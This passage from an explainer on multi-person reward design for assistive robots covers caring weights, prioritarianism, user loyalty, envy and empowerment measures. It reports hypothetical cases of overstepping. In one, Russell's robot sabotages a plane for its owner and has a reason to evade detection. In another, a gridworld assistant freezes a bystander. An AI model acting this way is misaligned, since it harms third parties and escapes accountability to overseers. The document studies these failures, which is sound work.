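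| Carol has 10 | 3 + 18 + 10 = 31 | 12 + 8 + 10 = 30 |
| Carol has 0 | 0 + 2 + 9 = 11 | 0 + 8 + 4 = 12 |

If Carol is well off, Alice's weight in the unequal state is one and a half times Bob's. If Carol is badly off, Alice moves up a rank and her weight is twice Bob's, which is enough to change the choice. The robot therefore has to find out how Carol is doing before it can make a choice that doesn't affect her. With a sum, it wouldn't need to, because her value would cancel out.

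## Who may be given more weight, and whether persons may be merged

A Gini weight depends on a person's rank, whereas a caring weight is fixed for each person, whatever happens to her. A designer who gives one student a weight of 3 and another a weight of 1 therefore needs a reason specific to those two students.

Most accounts start by giving everyone equal weight. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, and before them to the Chinese philosopher Mozi, who taught "inclusive care" in the fifth century BCE. *Sacrifice and Separate Persons* (2005) quotes the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that equal weights follow from what concern means. On his view, being concerned for someone means seeking what is good for her, so being equally concerned for everyone means giving their interests equal weight.

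Hardly anyone lives like this, but Russell gives a reason for holding machines to a stricter standard. People have rights that can conflict with a duty to help others, and we don't expect them to die to save strangers. A robot has no such rights, and Russell thinks we will certainly require it to sacrifice itself to save human lives. So if a robot favours someone, the reason has to concern the people it affects.

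### Reasons for giving someone more

If everyone's values are on one scale, a person who needs something badly or has a lot at stake doesn't need a larger weight, because her values already reflect this. With equal weights, the 20 points that the allergic student has at stake outweigh the combined 19 points that 19 other students would gain if the robot left the counter alone. Giving her a weight of 3 would count her stakes a second time. Need and high stakes do justify a larger weight if the designer has rescaled everyone's values to the same range, because rescaling removes the difference in stakes.

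Extra weight also applies to matters unrelated to the reason for it. If three flatmates care equally about the choice of radio station, one who has a weight of 3 because of an allergy outvotes the other two. Promises raise the same problem. A student who has booked the kitchen for Friday evening has a claim to it then, but not to a bigger say on Saturday about where the salt goes. A separate reward for honouring bookings would fit the promise better than a weight.

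Relationships and roles are harder to transfer to a machine. A parent may put her own child first, and most people would think less of her if she didn't. A robot has no children, but it can act for a parent, who would want it to fetch her own child from the nursery. A robot that cares for one patient can reasonably put that patient first if someone else is looking after the rest of the ward.

Consent is the most flexible reason for unequal weights, because people can agree to any weights they like. The students might agree to give double weight in May to anyone with exams. But the people who lose influence have to agree, and a student who moves in halfway through May won't have agreed to the arrangement.

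### Weighting how badly off someone is

All of these reasons single out particular people. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a view that gives priority to the worse off without naming anyone. On this view, prioritarianism, a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. The robot would score a final state as

$$\sum_i g\big(E_i(s)\big),$$

where $E_i(s)$ is person $i$'s expected value and $g$ is a function that rises more and more slowly. If $g$ is the square root, raising someone from 1 to 4 adds one unit to the score, and so does raising someone from 9 to 16.

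Unlike Gini weights, this rule ranks two options the same way regardless of how much the people unaffected by the choice have. With square roots, leaving Alice with 1 and Bob with 9 scores 1 + 3 = 4, and leaving each with 4 scores 2 + 2 = 4. The two options tie whether Carol has 10 or 0, because her square root adds the same amount to both.

However, the rule depends on where each person's scale starts. Adding a constant to one person's numbers doesn't change which option has the highest sum, but it can change which has the highest sum of square roots. Adding 5 to all of Alice's numbers turns the tie into 5.45 for the unequal option and 5 for the equal one. Square roots also fail for negative values, which are common in the kitchen because the values count the steps people have to take. One alternative is $g(v) = -2^{-v/5}$, which doubles the importance of a further point for every five points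 someone is worse off.

This function shows how weighting a level differs from weighting a person. Suppose the allergic student's flatmate is at 0. In a contaminated kitchen, where she is at −15, a small improvement for her counts eight times as much as the same improvement for him. In a clean kitchen, where she is at 5, her improvement counts half as much as his. She therefore gets strong protection from peanut dust without getting extra say over the radio.

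Half the weight may be too little for people who are better off, though. Harsanyi (1975) objected that maximin discriminates against the legitimate needs of anyone who is healthy, talented or comfortably off, and prioritarianism is a milder version of the same policy. The robot also has information only about how people are doing in the kitchen. A student whose father has just died may be doing well there, and the robot would then treat her as better off and give her less weight.

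A designer could apply $g$ to each function on a pooled list without knowing whose function each one is. But the robot would then treat a possible low value for one person as if it belonged to a separate, badly-off person. Suppose $g$ is the square root and only Alice will eat the chilli soup, which is worth 10 or 0 to her with equal probability, while the untouched vegetables are worth 3. The square root of her expected value is √5 ≈ 2.24 for the soup and √3 ≈ 1.73 for the vegetables, so the robot cooks. If it takes the square roots first and then averages them, the soup scores 1.58 and the robot leaves the vegetables alone.

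### Whether a robot may favour its user

The formula of Alamdari and colleagues already favours the user, although it has no separate term for her. The robot earns 10 points for serving a meal because somebody ordered it, so the weight on the robot's own reward, $\alpha_1$, works as a weight on that person. If all the students order equally often, each is favoured equally often. A student who never uses the robot is never favoured, but still has to make way for the others.

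Russell considers how far such loyalty should go, using a robot called Robbie and its owner, Harriet. In one story, Robbie considers only Harriet's preferences. She has arranged to meet a secretary-general on the evening of her twentieth wedding anniversary, so Robbie delays the official's plane by causing a computer fault. Making Harriet liable for the damage wouldn't help much, because Robbie would then have a reason to avoid detection. Even a law-abiding Robbie would push in at the supermarket checkout, and would walk past someone having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream didn't melt.

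In another story, Robbie gives everyone equal weight. Harriet comes home hungry, and Robbie tells her to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need help more urgently. Russell calls this the Somalia problem. Nobody would buy such a robot, so it would never help anyone. He suggests Robbie should have some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid, or that society should compensate her when it uses Robbie for other people. Robots could also coordinate so that they don't all leave for Somalia at once.

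If a robot's loyalty depended on its price, wealthy owners could buy one that more readily disadvantaged everyone else. A more basic problem is that there may be no single suitable weight. Suppose dinner is worth 10 to Harriet and the trip is worth 1,000 in total to people in Somalia. If everyone else has a weight of 1, Harriet's weight has to exceed 100 before Robbie stays to cook. Now suppose delaying the plane is worth 5 to Harriet and takes 4 from each of 100 passengers. Robbie leaves the plane alone only if her weight is below 80, so any weight that keeps Robbie at home also makes it delay the plane.

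The designer can avoid this by having Robbie apply the loss-only rule to strangers, which counts their losses but ignores their gains. With a weight of 2 for Harriet, cooking scores 20 and the trip to Somalia scores 0, so Robbie stays. Delaying the plane scores 10 − 400, so the plane leaves on time.

This arrangement gives a user some priority over people the robot could help, but very little over people it could harm. It still handles emergencies crudely. The rule counts any loss since the robot started, whoever caused it, so Robbie has a reason to help a shopper who collapses while it is in the queue, but not one who was already on the floor when it set out.

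### When friends add to someone's weight

Favouritism can also get into the reward without anyone choosing it, because people care about one another. Russell divides a person's utility into her own intrinsic wellbeing, such as warmth, food and safety, and a share of other people's. For Alice and Bob,

$$U_A = w_A + C_{AB}\,w_B, \qquad U_B = w_B + C_{BA}\,w_A,$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are their own wellbeing. The caring factor $C_{AB}$ measures how much Alice cares about Bob. Unlike a caring weight, which a designer sets, it describes a person's actual feelings.

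Suppose the designer sets all of the robot's caring weights to 1, but ten students each care 0.1 about Bob and nobody else cares about Carol. When the robot adds up everyone's utilities, it counts Bob's wellbeing once in his own utility and a tenth as much in each of the students' utilities. Bob's wellbeing therefore has a total weight of 1 + 10 · 0.1 = 2, while Carol's has a weight of 1. If the last portion of soup is worth 5 to Bob and 8 to Carol, the robot gives it to Bob, because 2 · 5 is more than 8.

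The effect is larger if people care about one another's overall utility. Russell mentions this version in a note and warns that it is circular. If Alice and Bob each add 0.9 of the other's utility to their own, their total $S$ satisfies $S = w_A + w_B + 0.9\,S$, so $S = 10\,(w_A + w_B)$. A devoted couple would count as much as twenty strangers. If each added all of the other's utility, the equations would generally have no solution.

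Caring about someone else can also leave a person with less. Suppose Bob gives Alice's wellbeing half the weight of his own, Alice gives Bob's none, and each person's wellbeing is the square root of the number of portions they get. The robot maximises the sum of their utilities, $1.5\,w_A + w_B$, so it gives nine of 13 portions to Alice and four to Bob. Alice has a wellbeing of 3 and Bob has 2, although Bob's overall utility, 2 + 0.5 · 3 = 3.5, is higher than hers.

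Russell acknowledges that this may seem unfair to Bob but argues that Bob would be at peace with it, and would even resist a transfer from Alice to himself. In this example, however, Bob would accept the transfer, because moving one portion from Alice to him raises his overall utility from 3.5 to about 3.65. Russell asks sceptics to imagine that Alice is Bob's newborn daughter. That case is different because a parent's caring factor might be above 1, as Bob's would have to be for him to turn down a portion worth the same to both of them.

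Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher of law, proposed leaving such concerns out. According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, a short article on preference utilitarianism, he distinguished personal preferences, which are about what a person does or gets, from external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. In his view, people's right to equal consideration in the distribution of goods and opportunities requires us to respect their personal preferences and ignore their external ones. Otherwise we count some people double, as the robot does with Bob.

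A defender of the full sum can reply that it counts nobody's preferences twice. Eleven people have preferences about Bob, and each of them counts once. We can also scale each friend's utility so that its weights add up to 1, which leaves her with 0.91 for herself and 0.09 for Bob. She has then given part of her own influence to Bob, as she is entitled to do. Yet Bob's wellbeing still has a total weight of 1.91. The dispute is therefore about whether people should have equal influence or whether their lives should count equally, because equal influence gives lives unequal weight when some people have more friends than others. For a robot that hands out food and keeps counters safe, equal protection seems the better aim, just as a hospital wouldn't treat patients in order of how many visitors they had.

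In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi also excludes all external preferences from the function that society should maximise, and refers to an earlier paper for the reasons. The exclusion fits awkwardly with the rest of his theory, which defines what is good for people by what they would prefer if they were well informed. He insists that parents who make sacrifices do so mainly for their children's happiness, not for the pleasure of helping. If so, the exclusion removes something that parents want very much.

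Alice's love for Bob can still count through its effect on her own wellbeing. If Bob is in hospital and Alice can't sleep, she is worse off, and the robot should include her loss like any other. If she hopes that a student she will never hear of again has a pleasant kitchen, the hope makes no difference to how her life goes. The line between such cases isn't always clear, and a popular student still gets somewhat more protection because more people suffer from worrying about him. A designer can also respect love without including it in the sum, by letting Alice give her portion to Bob if she wants to.

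All of this requires knowing whose value function is whose. On a pooled list, the robot couldn't tell whether a function that gives 3 points for leaving Bob some soup was Bob's own or a friend's. Dworkin's rule would keep the function if it were Bob's and remove it if it were a friend's.

### Envy and malice

The caring factor can be negative, in which case Alice gains when Bob loses. If twenty students each have a factor of −0.1 towards Bob, his wellbeing has a total weight of 1 − 2 = −1, even though nobody set that total directly. The robot is then rewarded as much for making the kitchen worse for him as it would normally be for making it better.

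In the 1977 paper that Russell draws on, Harsanyi chose to ignore sadism, envy, resentment and malice, because goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt another. This exclusion is narrower than his later one, since it still counts preferences that come from love. It also rests on what a decent helper would agree to do, rather than on Dworkin's complaint about double counting, which applies to kind preferences as much as to cruel ones.

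Envy is harder to remove than plain malice. Russell models it with an envy factor $E$ and a pride factor $P$, both of which multiply the gap between the two people:

$$U_A = w_A + C_{AB}\,w_B - E\,(w_B - w_A) + P\,(w_A - w_B) = (1+E+P)\,w_A + (C_{AB}-E-P)\,w_B.$$

If Alice cares 0.1 about Bob, envies him by 0.3 and has no pride, her utility is $1.3\,w_A - 0.2\,w_B$. Her envy makes the weight on Bob's wellbeing negative and raises the weight on her own to 1.3. If a designer only replaces the −0.2 with 0, Alice still has more influence than someone who envies nobody, so the designer also has to reduce the 1.3 to 1.

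She may not be able to find these numbers in the first place. Russell notes that it is hard to distinguish someone who cares a lot but also feels envy from someone who cares a little and feels none. Suppose one Alice has a caring factor of 0.65 and an envy factor of 0.5, and another has a caring factor of 0.1 and no envy. Their utilities are

$$1.5\,w_A + 0.15\,w_B \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_A + 0.1\,w_B.$$

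The first is 1.5 times the second, so the two Alices make the same choices in every situation, including gambles. But with the envy removed, one of them cares more than six times as much about Bob as the other does.

The slides of a talk by Russell (2019) list sadism, pride and envy as preferences to "zero out". In the book, Russell is more hesitant about pride and envy. These feelings are very common, and he thinks they may be essential to self-esteem, so he wants designers to consider the consequences carefully before ignoring them. He repeats a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, animals and a child in a flood but said he was happy because his neighbour had lost even more.

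The envy term can also hide a fair complaint. If the robot always stocks Bob's shelf before Alice's, she may object to the unequal treatment, but in the formula her objection looks the same as envy. Knowing how she feels about gaps between other people would help distinguish the two. Someone who objects to unequal treatment will also mind if Carol's shelf is empty and Bob's is full, while someone who is only envious has no reason to mind.

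### Whether adding up treats many people as one

Even a sum with equal weights and no envy faces an objection from political philosophy. John Rawls wrote that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." Chappell's *Value Receptacles* discusses this alongside the related charge that utilitarians see people as mere containers for happiness. *Separateness of Persons* explains the objection with a visit to the dentist, where a person sensibly accepts some pain now to avoid worse pain later. Utilitarians apply the same reasoning across different lives, imposing a harm on one person to prevent a greater harm to another. Rawls thought that this takes a principle suited to one person's choices and applies it to a whole society, as if all its members were a single person.

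Robert Nozick argued that using someone for another person's benefit doesn't sufficiently respect the fact that she is a separate person, whose life is the only one she has. Thomas Nagel suggested that we choose principles as if we were each about to split into all the people affected and live every one of their lives. Harsanyi instead had us imagine an equal chance of being anyone. With twelve people, that means a one-in-twelve risk of living the worst life, which a good average may make worth taking. After Nagel's split, one of the people I become is certain to live that life.

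The robot faces such a choice when deciding whether to defrost the freezer tonight. Defrosting will make the kitchen unusable for the evening, a loss of 5 points, but the freezer will work better next month, a gain of 8. In one flat, a student lives alone, so both the loss and the gain are hers. In another, Alice moves out tomorrow and Bob moves in, so Alice loses 5 and Bob gains 8. The sum is 3 in both flats, so the robot defrosts both freezers.

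The student who lives alone has no complaint, since next month she will have more than she gave up, but Alice gets nothing back. Bob could in principle give her 6 of his 8 points, which would leave both of them better off, but the sum is the same whether he does or not.

An unindexed distribution makes this worse. It contains a loss of 5 and a gain of 8, each with a probability of one half, but doesn't assign either to a person. If the robot could later make up for the lost evening, perhaps with a packed lunch, the distribution wouldn't show who should get it. It also couldn't record a complaint from Alice as hers. With indices, the robot could at least find out who has lost. Indices alone don't answer Rawls, because an indexed sum makes the same choice in the second flat, but they allow the designer to add compensation or use a rule other than a sum.

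Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* distinguishes rights from collective goals, and the distinction fits the two formulas well. A right is an "individuated" political aim, meaning that protecting some opportunity or liberty for a particular person counts in favour of a decision. A collective goal, such as economic efficiency, isn't individuated, so we can justify giving one person less just by showing that the total is higher. The average over a pooled list is a collective goal. A designer can still protect a right that everyone has without knowing who might claim it, for example by forbidding the robot to leave allergens on any counter. But if the right comes from a booking, a promise or a claim to compensation, she needs to know who holds it.

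Hare denied that giving people equal weight merges them. In his view, a utilitarian treats other people's interests as a prudent person treats her own present and future interests, and equal concern requires this. Hare has a point, because weighing two people's interests doesn't turn them into one person. The robot can count Alice's loss as hers and still decide that Bob's gain is larger. But this shows only that someone who adds up gains and losses can recognize that Alice and Bob are different people, while Rawls and Nozick think that this difference should sometimes change the decision.

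### Parfit's reply

Parfit questioned the other half of the comparison. He was a reductionist about personal identity, meaning he thought a person's continued existence consists only in physical and psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, with no deeper fact behind them. In *Comments* (Parfit, 1986), he concludes that compensation between different moments of one life is as problematic as compensation between different people. If the boundary between Alice and Bob is less deep than it seems, then perhaps a trade-off between them isn't so different from a visit to the dentist.

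But the argument can lead in the opposite direction. If compensation within a life is equally problematic, we might conclude that the robot should be more careful in the first flat, not that it may be less careful in the second. The student who loses her evening would then be a little like a different person from the student who enjoys the freezer next month, and she might have a complaint.

In this case, Parfit's reply does little to justify the sum. Next month, the student will remember the lost evening, still have most of the same plans, and probably be glad that she put up with it. None of these connections exists between Alice and Bob. A reductionist can therefore accept that the two flats differ in degree and still think the difference is very large. Parfit's reply is more persuasive over longer periods. If the robot made a student miserable at twenty to make her comfortable at seventy,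 so few connections might remain that her sacrifice would look more like Alice's.

Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, strongly disagrees with Parfit's case for a more impersonal ethics, including the practical conclusions Parfit draws from reductionism about personal identity. One can accept this theory of identity and still reject the conclusion about ethics. Whatever identity consists in, someone in the second flat can't cook her dinner tonight, and she will ask the robot why.

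### The reply from ignorance

The pooled list also has a more modest defence, which needs no theory of persons. Alamdari and colleagues write that their distribution does not assume that individual agents or subgroups exist. It describes what the robot knows, and averaging over the robot's guesses does not imply that the people behind them are one person. Similarly, a doctor who has to treat an unconscious stranger can choose what works best for most patients without assuming that those patients are one person.

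This defence is sound if the robot can't tell which of the two flats it is in. The robot has to do something about the freezer, and it couldn't compensate Alice anyway, because it doesn't know that she exists. The defence is weaker for a designer who had the names and left them out because the pooled formula was simpler. The defence also weakens the longer the robot stays in the flat.

Suppose the robot makes a similar trade every evening for 30 evenings, and each trade leaves one of two students 5 points worse off and the other 8 points better off. If Alice always loses, she ends up with −150 and Bob with 240. If they take turns, each loses 75 and gains 120, so both are 45 points better off and both could have agreed to the arrangement at the start. The pooled list gives an average of 1.5 points per student per evening in either case. The robot would need a record of who lost on which evening,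 with a code number for each student, to tell the two cases apart. It could keep such a record and still use the pooled list to guess what people want.

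## Protecting what people can do instead of what they want

Every reward described so far depends on an estimate of what people want, even where it doesn't matter whose wants they are. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) avoids such estimates for three reasons. People's preferences change, predictions of their goals remain uncertain, and the same behaviour can fit more than one set of preferences, as with the two Alices who made the same choices with and without envy.

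Even a good guess about what someone wants can do harm. Suppose a student has made tea on 29 of the last 30 evenings, so the robot leaves the kettle out for her and uses up the flour. She can't bake on the one evening when she wants to. A robot that kept baking possible wouldn't have needed to predict which evening that would be.

The alternative is to reward the agent based on what people can do after it acts. The future-task bonus and attainable utility preservation apply this idea to the agent's own abilities, while the two methods below apply it to people's abilities.

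### Keeping skills usable

Alamdari and colleagues represent a skill as an option, which has an initiation set (the states from which a person can start), a policy to follow and a stopping condition. For cooking soup, the allergic student's initiation set contains only disinfected kitchens, while her flatmate's also contains dusty ones. The reward uses only the initiation sets:

$$r_{\text{option}}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal,} \\ \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{I \in \mathcal{O}} P(I)\,\mathbb{1}[s' \in I] & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal.} \end{cases}$$

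Here $\mathcal{O}$ is a list of initiation sets, and $P(I)$ is the probability that the next person will attempt the skill whose initiation set is $I$. The term $\mathbb{1}[s' \in I]$ is 1 if that skill can start from the final state $s'$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the probability that the next person can start the skill they attempt. Like the pooled list of value functions, this sum doesn't require knowing how many people there are.

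The sum is never negative, which removes the robot's reason to stay in the kitchen forever. If the robot loses points for its own steps, staying only adds to the loss and delays a possible bonus.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the formula in a gridworld with a locked mail room. The agent fetches the only key, collects a package, and must then leave the key in one of three places. Five others are equally likely to come later for their own packages, but some can't enter every room. The table shows the agent's reward for each place, ignoring discounting and the steps that every route shares. Here $x$ and $y$ are the extra steps to the second room and to the common area, compared with the first room.

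| Key left in | Who can reach it | Weight 1 | Weight 5 | Weight 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | C and D (40%) | 0.4 | 2 | 10 |
| Room 2 | A, B, C and D (80%) | 0.8 − $x$ | 4 − $x$ | 20 − $x$ |
| Common area | All five (100%) | 1 − $y$ | 5 − $y$ | 25 − $y$ |

The agent left the key in Room 1 at a weight of 1, in Room 2 at a weight of 5, and in the common area at a weight of 25. These choices limit how long the detours can be. If Room 2 is $x$ steps further than Room 1, preferring it at a weight of 5 requires 4 − $x$ ≥ 2, so $x$ is at most 2. The choice of Room 1 at a weight of 1 means $x$ is at least 1. The common area must be between one and five steps further than Room 2, because the agent rejects it at a weight of 5 and accepts it at 25. Leaving the key where everyone can reach it therefore takes between two and seven more steps than leaving it in the nearest room.

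The last move helps only E, who is one person in five, so it is worthwhile when the weight exceeds five times the extra steps. The formula protects abilities, but it still averages over people, so a restriction that affects few people counts for little. If E were one person in a hundred, the weight would have to exceed a hundred times the extra steps, and an agent with a weight of 25 wouldn't take even one extra step for her.

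The reward also doesn't depend on how hard a skill is to use. A short student who can fetch a chair to reach the salt can start cooking whether the salt is on the top shelf or the bottom one, so the robot earns the same reward for either shelf. Alamdari and colleagues give a variant that multiplies each term by a value function for the skill, but the values must be positive. If cooking soup is worth −6 because it takes six steps, a usable kitchen adds −6 and an unusable one adds 0, so the robot earns more by making soup impossible.

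### Measuring a person's power

A more general approach, which doesn't require anyone to write a list of skills, is to measure how much control people have over what happens next. The best-known measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that a person's action can carry about the state that follows. For example, someone with eight buttons that each open a different door has three bits of empowerment, but would have none if all the buttons opened the same door.

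Heitzig and Potham count goals instead. A goal is a set of states that a person might want to bring about, such as all the states in which there is soup at eight o'clock. For each goal $g$ that person $h$ might have, the robot estimates the probability $V_h(g)$ that she would reach it if she tried. It doesn't try to find out which goal she actually has. Probabilities run from 0 to 1 for everyone, so nobody can be a utility monster. The list of goals has to cover every possible course of events, because a person with no reachable goal would make a later formula divide by zero.

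The estimate allows for people's limits. In the model, a person acts partly out of habit. Otherwise, she chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is her chance of reaching the goal after that action and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks better actions over worse ones. If only one button is right and $\beta$ is 3, she picks it 95% of the time from two buttons but only 17% of the time from a hundred.

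In the model, she also expects the robot to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham include this assumption to give the robot a reason to make commitments that people can rely on, and they don't claim it is realistic.

The next step adds up the goals:

$$X_h = \sum_{g} V_h(g)^{\zeta}, \qquad W_h = \log_2 X_h.$$

$W_h$ is the person's power in bits. Someone who can choose among $k$ goals and reach any of them with certainty has an $X$ of $k$. The exponent $\zeta$ is above 1, so reliable choices count for more than unreliable ones. With a $\zeta$ of 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives an $X$ of 2, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in total, gives 4 · (½)² = 1.

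Suppose the robot can cook either soup or rice and has two buttons. If the buttons have no labels, the model assumes the student presses one at random. She reaches each goal half the time, so $X$ is 2 · (½)² = 0.5, or −1 bit. If the robot ignores her and cooks soup, one goal is certain and the other impossible, so $X$ is 1, or 0 bits. If it labels the buttons and she presses the right one 95% of the time, $X$ is about 1.8, or 0.85 bits. The robot therefore labels the buttons and cooks the dish on the one she presses, without guessing which dish she wants.

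It also avoids giving her too many buttons. With the same $\beta$ and $\zeta$, the best number of buttons is $e^3 - 1$, or about 19. A hundred dishes give an $X$ of 2.8, slightly less than four dishes, because she presses the wrong button so often. An agent that maximised empowerment would keep adding dishes, since empowerment assumes people make no mistakes.

### Adding up two people's power

For a group, the robot's reward in each state is

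$$U = -\Big(\sum_h X_h^{-\xi}\Big)^{\eta}.$$

Heitzig and Potham set $\xi$ to 1, so each person contributes $1/X_h$, and the robot tries to make the sum of these fractions small. The number $\eta$ is slightly above 1, which discourages the robot from giving people a lot of power at one time and very little at another. When the robot chooses between two states and either would be certain to result, $\eta$ doesn't affect the choice.

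Suppose the robot has time for one job. Alice can always skip dinner, and she has a 50% chance of making soup in the cluttered kitchen. Bob can reach four goals for certain. The robot can either stock Bob's shelf, which doubles the number of goals he can reach, or clear the counter, which raises Alice's chance of making soup to 90%.

| | Alice's $X$ | Bob's $X$ | Total bits | Sum of $1/X$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
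| Do nothing | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 4 | 2.32 | 1.05 |
| Stock Bob's shelf | 1.25 | 8 | 3.32 | 0.93 |
| Clear the counter | 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 | 4 | 2.86 | 0.80 |

Adding up the bits would favour Bob, but the sum of fractions favours Alice, even though she gains only a better chance at one dish and Bob would have gained four new goals. Helping Bob instead would give a higher sum only if the robot raised his total above 400 goals, because Alice's 0.8 stays in the sum however many goals he has.

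The measure doesn't give anyone a utility function, but it does treat people separately. Suppose two students can each reach two goals in one flat, while in another flat one student can reach three and the other only one. A pooled list would show four goals in both flats, but the sum of fractions is 1 in the first (1/2 + 1/2) and 1.33 in the second (1/3 + 1). The robot therefore has to track what each person can do, which takes a head count and a model of how each person behaves. The options formula requires neither. Nobody has to choose caring weights, though, because the allergic student gets priority only while she has few choices.

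The robot maximises the measure only "softly", so it usually takes the best action but sometimes takes another. Heitzig and Potham expect any formula for power to miss something important, and they worry that full maximisation would drive whatever the formula misses to an extreme. In their experiment, the robot takes an action 32 times as often as one with twice the expected long-term loss.

That experiment used a small gridworld with one simulated human behind a locked door. Every open square was a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without any information about which square the human wanted to reach. The reward can therefore produce useful help in a simple case, but the experiment included only one human, so it didn't test how the robot would divide its help among several people.

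### The 2026 version

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, August 2026) rebuilds the measure from axioms, which lead to many of the same formulas. For example, if delaying all of a person's goals equally should never change which of two situations gives her more power, each goal's contribution has to be its probability raised to some exponent. A preference for reliable choices then requires an exponent above 1. The axioms don't determine its exact size, and Heitzig and Potham still recommend 2.

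Each step of delay now reduces the chance of reaching a goal, and a goal that the current state satisfies counts as reached. Because every state must satisfy some goal, nobody's power can fall below 0 bits.

How the formula counts delay changes how often the robot asks for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces a goal's worth by 1%. Under the 2025 formula, which didn't count the time taken by the final, successful round of questions, the robot asks her to confirm twice before it acts. The new formula counts that time, and the robot asks once.

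The total for a group is now

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)},$$

where $I_h$ is person $h$'s power in bits. Since $2^{-I_h}$ is the same as $1/X_h$, a $\xi$ of 1 gives the logarithm of the earlier sum of fractions. The authors add a further parameter for the robot's aversion to uncertainty. When it is 1, the reward at each step is the 2025 reward again, apart from the new way of calculating each goal's probability.

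The very powerful get almost no weight because the authors are mainly concerned that people may lose power. One of their axioms requires that adding a person with unlimited power leaves the total unchanged. Combined with the other axioms, this means each extra bit a person has reduces the weight of her next bit, by half if $\xi$ is 1. Doubling the choices of someone with 1,024 goals therefore counts 1/1,024 as much as doubling the choices of someone with one.

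A less welcome consequence of the same axiom is that adding a person with less than unlimited power lowers the total. If Carol moves in with eight goals open to her and nobody else loses anything, the sum of fractions rises by 1/8, so the total falls. A robot that could influence the number of people would therefore have a reason to keep it down. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their approach, like theories of welfare, is likely to raise problems of population ethics.

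They also work out how well the total protects a person's last choice. If everyone has one bit, no gain to $k$ others can justify taking one person's bit away, as long as $k$ is at most $2^{\xi} - 1$. With a $\xi$ of 1, this protects her against one other person but not two. Suppose three students can each choose between two dishes, for a sum of 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. If the robot leaves the first with one dish and gives the other two five each, the sum falls to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, so the robot makes the trade. To protect one student against the other eleven in a residence of twelve, $\xi$ would have to be about 3.6. With $\xi$ that high, the total depends much more on whoever has the least power, and the robot will do less for everyone else.

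### When helping a user takes power from someone else

Most assistants serve one user, and protecting that user's choices may limit other people's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for her colleagues to arrange their own meetings. The colleagues are bystanders, people affected by an agent that is working for someone else.

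Yang and colleagues measure a bystander's loss with a form of empowerment. In their experiments, they estimate how much the bystander's first move reveals about where she will be three steps later if all other moves are random. They sum these estimates over the whole run. An assistant "disempowers" the bystander if her total is lower than with an assistant that acts at random.

Their gridworlds are five squares by five, with walls and boxes that block the way. A user and a bystander each walk to a goal square, and a new goal appears whenever they reach one. The assistant can move boxes in all four conditions. In the first two it has a body, and it can only push boxes in the first but can also pull them in the second. In the third and fourth it has no body and can move any box from anywhere, and in the fourth it can also freeze the bystander for three steps. The researchers generated 100 layouts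 for each condition and trained the assistant in two ways, to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost power.

| Assistant's abilities | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes boxes | 43 | 49 |
| Pushes and pulls boxes | 56 | 61 |
| Moves any box | 31 | 58 |
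| Moves any box and can freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

The paper's definition counts any decrease, however small. If the reported rates of 27–96% follow that definition, an assistant with no real effect would still come out below the random one in about half of the layouts, and five of the eight rates are fairly close to half. The 96% is much harder to explain as noise. A random assistant also isn't the same as no assistant, because it may block a corridor or clear it by accident.

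The clearest result is that the objective matters once the assistant can do a lot. The difference between the two objectives is statistically significant in the last two conditions but not in the first two. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes her to stop it. The other assistant calculates the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it already allows for her movements and has less reason to prevent them.

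The bystander could also lose power without anyone attacking her. In one layout, the assistant pushed some boxes towards her goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal square for the rest of the run. In another, a box trapped her in a corner from the start. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so the assistant had no reason to move the box and left her there.

The researchers then rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, using 110 new layouts in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 106 of these layouts. This was a far higher rate than in the earlier layouts, so the surroundings matter as well as the objective. In those 106 layouts, the joint reward raised the bystander's empowerment 52% of the time and made no significant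 difference otherwise. The bystander also reached her goals more often, but the user reached her own less often.

The joint reward gives both people a weight of 1, though Yang and colleagues note that no choice of weights is obviously correct. It requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which would be hard in an office with thirty of them. Heitzig and Potham's total would instead give more weight to whoever has less power, but their experiment had only one human, so it doesn't show whether the user would lose more or less under that weighting.

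### Choices that nobody wants

A measure that counts all possible goals equally also counts goals that nobody has. Alamdari and colleagues raise this problem for empowerment, which may rise because of things people have no interest in controlling. The problem also applies to Heitzig and Potham's measure. In the 2026 version, the bits from independent choices add up. A choice among four meals adds two bits, and a lamp with 64 colours adds six. If a student had neither, the robot would give her the lamp before the choice of meals.

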